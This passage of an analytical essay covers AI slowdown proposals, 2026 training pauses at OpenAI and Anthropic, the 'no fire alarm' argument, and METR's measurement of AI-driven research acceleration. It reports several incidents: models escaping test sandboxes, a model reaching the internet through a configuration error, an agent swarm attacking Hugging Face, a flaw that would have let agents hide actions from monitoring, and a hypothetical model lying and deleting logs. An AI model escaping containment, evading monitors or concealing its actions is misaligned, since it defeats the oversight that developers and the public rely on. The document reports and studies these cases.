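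The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Mowshowitz collected other objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Many critics think that one government or the other would never agree. Others think superintelligence is too distant to justify slowing down at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours a complete halt, expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He still thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop completely. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a full halt but thinks it would be unstable and hard to win support for.

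Plan A's low odds matter less if parts of it are useful without the rest. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. For example, he suggests the government could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. That rule is reasonable for a company that expects a pause to use up its lead, but it offers no protection in a close race.

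Anthropic gave up some of its lead that year by delaying a release. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts. Companies stopped or postponed training on three later occasions.

| When | Company | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
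|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models for deployment | A model escaped its test environment | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

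*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Partly because of this attack, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He feared that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Both reasons concern how close the danger is,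 which explains how he could reject a pause in 2023 but favour slowing down three years later.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his essay, he prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. A developer whose model reached a set level of capability would have to provide evidence of particular safety properties before going further. Governments might also have to exempt the companies' coordination from competition law.

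Anthropic adopted the first proposal immediately, and OpenAI promised to match it. Rival companies publicly agreed that development should slow down, but putting that into practice was harder, according to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

OpenAI's next pause came eight days after the essay. A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

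On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The eleven-day pause was long enough to repair containment but far too short for the alignment research that advocates of a late slowdown have in mind.

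Anthropic's delay is closer to the planned use of a lead. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wanted companies to slow down enough to get through "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" safely. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January to improve its security and alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company may extend the delay if it needs to.

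UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to areas such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the delay.

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the benefit has to come from how the company uses the six weeks. Better security would still be useful in crunch time, even if the delay hardly changes when crunch time comes.

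In the same model, a rule that applies repeatedly has larger effects. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much each rule would delay two milestones if it applied throughout the takeoff.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
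|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges. Still, a waiting period causes more delay in the late stages, when AI is more capable and the case for slowing is strongest. Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice.

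Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any American lead over China would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to China. The group he works for considers a late slowdown the most valuable kind, but he wants an early pause because a treaty that takes effect late requires talks well before then.

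Outsiders can't easily check what the companies have done. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the AI industry, points out that only Anthropic saw the original November date and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. In its share-sale filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new models on 9 November, and the 14-day wait exempts safety work, with Anthropic deciding what counts as safety work.

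The embedded evaluators should help with this. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has fully kept its promise to give them the same access as an employee, because both have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that a law requiring risk reports would do much unless someone could penalise a company for writing a misleading one.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. Such a limit would slow development only after AI had passed human ability, so companies could accept it without slowing down now.

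## Whether anyone would recognise the period while it is happening

To plan around crunch time, a company has to know when to use the lead it has saved, a foundation when to start spending its savings, and a researcher when to finish training. Hadshar thought in 2023 that even if crunch time was real, they might never be sure it had arrived.

### How people could miss it

Hadshar contrasted two ways someone's belief that crunch time has begun could develop. The probability they give it could jump from 5% to 65%, or it could hover at 48% throughout the period. In the second case the decisions would be just as important, but nobody would get a signal to change what they were doing. She thought it hardly matters whether important decisions are bunched together if nobody is confident enough that they are.

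Hadshar had several reasons to expect doubt about whether crunch time had begun to last. The key facts might be private to one AI company. Incentives might distort people's judgement, as might whatever strange things AI systems were doing by then. Nobody had agreed in advance which signs would show that the period was starting. She knew of no research on such signs and hoped somebody would do some.

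Some people might also recognise the period long before others. Hadshar thought a crunch time known to only one laboratory would be very different from one known to 5% of the educated public, or one accepted by most of the world. People with very short timelines presumably always believe that it has started or is already over, so their saying so is weak evidence.

Lasting doubt about whether crunch time has begun harms some plans more than others. A researcher who thinks there is a 48% chance that it has can move half of her projects to urgent work, but a group whose plan relies on a signal has to either send it or not. The reader of Tyre's post who proposed a reserve of volunteers asked who would declare crunch time, on what evidence and how far ahead, and whether there should be several levels of alert. Several levels would help, because a 48% chance could then justify a partial response,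 such as asking volunteers to warn their employers.

### Smoke and fire alarms

Yudkowsky had already argued that no clear signal would come. His October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

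Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm while checking how the others react, and everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. It creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

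In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would bring general agreement that AGI is close. Even people close to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Most people would find a breakthrough even harder to predict, because its date depends on what the leading project knows, and they know less than Wright or Fermi did.

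Impressive results don't reliably show that AGI is close, because the first feats machines manage tend to be ones that turn out to be easier than people thought. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about how close AGI was. Researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, so AGI could seem distant even when it is close.

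Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One said that programs would not reach 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and within a few months it was about 70%. Researchers' longer forecasts were also unreliable. In a survey of 352 researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years. For respondents randomly chosen to be asked about every task instead, it was 44 years.

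Yudkowsky picked the examples of Wright and Fermi to make his point, so they don't show how often experts are this wrong. His argument about embarrassment doesn't depend on them. He suggested that anyone who feels too uncertain to act on a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years imagine that everyone else also gave it 50% and agreed on what to do. If the discomfort disappears, it didn't come from uncertainty about the date. He added that once everyone does agree, the work will no longer be neglected, so those who waited will have little left to contribute. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) advertised the essay with its closing warning that people who put off acting will help too late "in the best case".

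Nine years later, the social barrier has fallen further than he expected. He predicted that in the last years the heads of major AI groups would still be publishing articles telling people not to worry. Instead, Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). But there is still no agreement of the kind an alarm would create. NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, and President Trump both disagreed with Amodei.

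Grace (2021), who had led the survey of 352 researchers, doubted that people rely on alarms at all. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a real fire alarm rang, and the person seated among actors stayed put. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths shop in 1979, all in the restaurant. Some customers there reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving, though Grace wasn't sure how well the evidence supports that explanation.

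Grace argues that people usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. No single event made everyone accept that the world is round, for example. She concludes that each person can choose how early in this process to act, and should correct for the group's bias towards looking calm. She admits that the process isn't obviously good enough for AI. It suits the years before crunch time better than crunch time itself, when public opinion would have to change within months.

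She also suggested that a fire alarm helps because it provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Similarly, a hypochondriac is more likely to be believed if he has a device that measures his blood oxygen. Published measurements of AI could help an official defend a decision to act early.

### How much a sign is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that crunch time has begun, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then three signs appear, each twice as likely if crunch time has begun as if it has not. Each sign doubles the odds, so they rise to 8 to 9, or a 47% chance.

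This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. If all three come from one company's data, a single flaw in the data could have produced all of them. In the extreme case they count as one sign, which makes the odds 2 to 9 and the chance only 18%.

The difference could change what a planner does. In the ten-year example with diminishing returns, betting half of one's effort on a particular year was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above about 21%. A belief of 47% is well above that threshold, and 18% is just below it.

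The same arithmetic shows how belief could hover near 48%. A fourth independent sign would raise the person's estimate from 47% to 64%, but if the next piece of evidence were instead twice as likely in ordinary times as in crunch time, the estimate would fall to 31%. If encouraging and discouraging results kept alternating, it would swing between 31% and 47% throughout the period. A single sign ten times as likely during crunch time would do more than three weak ones, raising the estimate from 10% to 53%.

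Whether a 48% chance is enough to justify acting depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. If acting during crunch time does four times as much good as acting by mistake does harm, any chance above 20% is enough. If the good and the harm are equal, the chance has to be above 50%, and someone stuck at 48% would never act. Hadshar's worry is therefore most serious for steps that sacrifice a lot and are hard to repeat, such as a company using up its lead. Most of the preparations that Tyre recommended would be worth doing at a much lower probability.

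### Signs and triggers chosen in advance

In 2023 Stein-Perlman expected to predict crunch time fairly well about a year ahead, by noticing that AI systems had nearly dangerous capabilities. A reader who believed that crunch time had already begun asked which of Stein-Perlman's predictors had not yet been triggered. The question was fair, because "nearly dangerous" is no easier to recognise than "crunch time" unless somebody lists the capabilities.

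Cotra gave a more concrete list in her interview with 80,000 Hours, which included companies publishing their highest internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they had a product to release. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, but a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it.

She thought benchmarks alone would not make anyone sound the alarm, because models eventually reach the top score on each one and researchers have to build a harder one. Even a perfect score on every benchmark of late 2025 would not have convinced her that a system could take over the world. She therefore wanted to know what share of a company's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This would show how capable the systems were and how much the staff deferred to them. For AI research to go extremely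 fast, AI systems will also have to do most of the managing and approving, because people can only approve things so quickly.

She would add staff surveys, any controlled trials that companies run on their own employees, and reports of the worst cases of misbehaviour, such as a model that lied and then covered up the logs. The best sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, which she called "a very late but also very clear signal". The early signs on her list are easy to dismiss, and by the time the convincing one appears, the period may already have started.

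Cotra thought the evidence should be public, because a government office with 10 or even 50 people would struggle to interpret it and to make others listen. She compared the alarm it could cause to the early warnings about Covid, and to the weeks of argument that followed Joe Biden's poor debate performance and ended his candidacy. Rumours at parties in San Francisco can't have that effect on officials in Washington or Brussels. The evidence would be especially powerful if a well-known sceptic, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, changed his mind after seeing it.

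She expected companies to resist, because competitors will try to copy a company that reports its research is speeding up, and investors will lose confidence in one that reports slow progress.

Parties can avoid arguing over whether crunch time has begun by agreeing in advance to take a particular action when a measurement passes a set level. ptd proposes such a trigger: safety would get a quarter of computing power once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hadshar liked the related idea of preparing plans for particular events, partly because they would be useful even if the important decisions turned out not to come close together. But a trigger still needs a measurement that people accept, and the events of 2026 show how hard that is to get.

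### What the measurements showed in 2026

In September, Anthropic reported that, by its own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people supervised it, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Eastmoney's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) reports that more than 90% of tasks involved at least collaboration between AI and people, but that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

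Claude's share of the work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. This looks like the jump Hadshar hoped for, but the share doesn't measure how much faster research became. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast.

Other internal figures are even harder to convert into a speed. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, according to the company's share-sale filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September. Between July and September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Indian Express adds that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Rai's figures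 don't include the share of code that AI systems also reviewed, which Cotra particularly wanted to see.

Anthropic was more cautious in its August Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

The best evidence so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October and published its findings on 5 November. It reviewed the scores of released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and employee surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR interviewed about 15 employees. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then,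 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. It gave little weight to the employees' estimates because they were quick answers to informal polls, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The company's staff feel 12 times as productive and write 45 times as much code, but its models are apparently improving about twice as fast as before.

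METR's figure also has weaknesses. Its index covers tasks with clear answers, on which AI systems improve most easily. The years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public version of a full report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show others how to go faster. He accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. His reasons may be good, but the effect is the one Hadshar described, in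 which the key facts stay inside one laboratory.

The same problem arises with unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. According to thezvi, even specialists were surprised, since METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This supports Yudkowsky's point that people outside the leading project are the last to know.

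Incentives may have affected Anthropic's own accounts of its pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR compared the public and private versions of the August Risk Report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". In the share-sale filing, Anthropic told investors that its internal use of Claude was continuously accelerating development and strengthening its lead. A company has reason to sound cautious to regulators and fast to shareholders, so readers may judge the pace differently depending on which document they read.

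In their twofold comparisons, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the present with the past. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.18, so AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast. That is consistent with Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

If a company promised to take some action once its progress had doubled in speed, but did not specify how to calculate the speed, the choice of method would determine whether it had to act.

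| How someone reads METR's evidence | Speed-up | Does a twofold trigger go off? |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 | No |
| Top of the 95% interval | 2.8 | Yes |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 1.5 | No |
| Estimate that includes other companies' models | 1.4 | No |
| Pace with AI compared with pace without it | About 1.6 | No |

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind, called "dramatic acceleration". thezvi quotes Cotra as thinking that the company had probably already crossed it. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own assessment against the policy in the coming weeks. So people still had to argue about whether the company had crossed the threshold, even though it had been set in advance. A better trigger would specify the index, the years to compare, which end of the interval counts, and an outside evaluator to make the decision.

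METR's best-known public measure stopped giving precise readings in the same year. It estimates the longest task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete half of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Anyone watching this measure for a sudden rise could no longer tell whether one had happened, which is the problem with benchmarks that Cotra had described.

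OpenAI's evidence is thinner. In September it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. Also in September, the technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading predates METR's report and concerns a different company, so both could be right.

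The share of Anthropic's work led by Claude, the company's code figures and staff polls, and METR's estimate all rest on data from Anthropic, so they are close to a single piece of evidence. By the earlier arithmetic, if that evidence and OpenAI's claim each double the odds and Naam's reading halves them, a 10% prior rises only to 18%. If METR's independence and unusual access make the Anthropic evidence worth a factor of four, the prior rises to 31%. These weights are guesses, but they leave anyone who starts from 10% far from certain.

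### Two verdicts on whether it has begun

In January 2025 Alex Lintz, who works on AI governance, wrote that there was a good chance that crunch time was beginning and that this should change what people worked on. Forecasts had become much shorter, and Altman and Amodei had both recently said they expected AGI within three years. OpenAI had found a way to get better answers by letting models run for longer, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied it cheaply. OpenAI and its partners planned to invest $100 billion that year. A new US president had also made many plans written for a Democratic administration obsolete.

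Lintz wasn't certain that powerful AI would arrive within four years, but he thought even a 30% chance could be enough to make that case the top priority. He also expected companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer, so outsiders would know less about how far AI had got. Anthropic's unreleased models of 2026 fit that forecast. Another of his reasons, that the dangers of AI hardly featured in public debate, no longer applies.

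Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, disagreed in 2026: "I don't think we're in the crunch time." He thinks today's methods produce unlimited progress only on tasks where a computer can check the answer. In his view, making models larger improves them at everything, but nobody can scale them up much faster, and data from human experts helps only as fast as people can produce it.

Ruthenis accepts that AI systems could become superhuman at AI research, because it is fairly easy to check, and that this could set off a feedback loop. He expects the loop to go only as far as present methods can take it. His evidence is that AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems without introducing new concepts. He thinks even OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was a very laborious construction from known parts. He concedes that more training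 might eventually produce new concepts, and that AI systems good at hacking could cause a global disaster.

One reader doubted that an AI system would need new concepts to cause human extinction. Ruthenis replied that it would need long-term strategic skill, which is hard to train because nobody can check it quickly. It would also need control over a great deal of machinery, which he thought would take perhaps five more years. Another reader agreed that the endgame had not begun but thought this was the run-up to it, since current systems will help build whatever comes next.

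Part of the disagreement is about what "crunch time" means. Cotra's crunch time begins when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. Ruthenis doesn't rule that out, but he denies that it would lead to uncontrollable superintelligence soon after. He also hesitated to publish his post, partly because public alarm might help drastic regulation pass and there might not be another good moment for it. If he is right, late 2026 could be crunch time in Hadshar's sense for people who work on AI law, even though AI is years from being able to take over.

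Two measurements would show whose view of the technology is more accurate. The first is METR's comparison, repeated in late 2027. If better tools gave only a one-time gain, Anthropic's models would still be improving at about twice the old pace, but a compounding feedback loop would push the pace well beyond that. The second is AI's performance on research that can't be scored automatically. Kirgis and his colleagues ran such a test in 2026. Expert reviewers rejected both papers, but they knew an AI had written them. A repeat should hide this from reviewers and use many more papers.

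A reader of Ruthenis's post suggested a purer test. A company would train a model on data with nothing about general relativity, give it one textbook on the subject, and ask it to do the work of a competent graduate student. This would show whether the model could learn and use new concepts, but only a developer that controls the training data could run it.

| Pace of improvement in late 2027 | Experts still reject AI's open-ended research | Experts often accept it |
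|---|---|---|
| About twice the old pace | Ruthenis's picture holds, and AI gave research a one-off boost | AI could do much of the safety work, with time left to use it |
| Several times the old pace | Cotra's crunch time has begun, but AI may be little help outside AI research | Cotra's crunch time has begun, and AI can help with most of the work |

METR's method could detect a change in pace only if the change were large. Its present interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it would detect a rise to four times the old pace but not a rise to 2.5 times. Measuring every three months would show a trend sooner, if the company included its unreleased models each time. The natural deadline for Lintz's claim is early 2028, when the three years that Altman and Amodei gave in early 2025 run out.

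Hadshar's definition of crunch time depends on decisions, so no measurement of AI systems could settle whether it is happening. If legislatures write the rules for AI companies in 2027 and seldom reopen them, late 2026 will turn out to have been crunch time for the people who drafted those rules, whatever AI models could do then.
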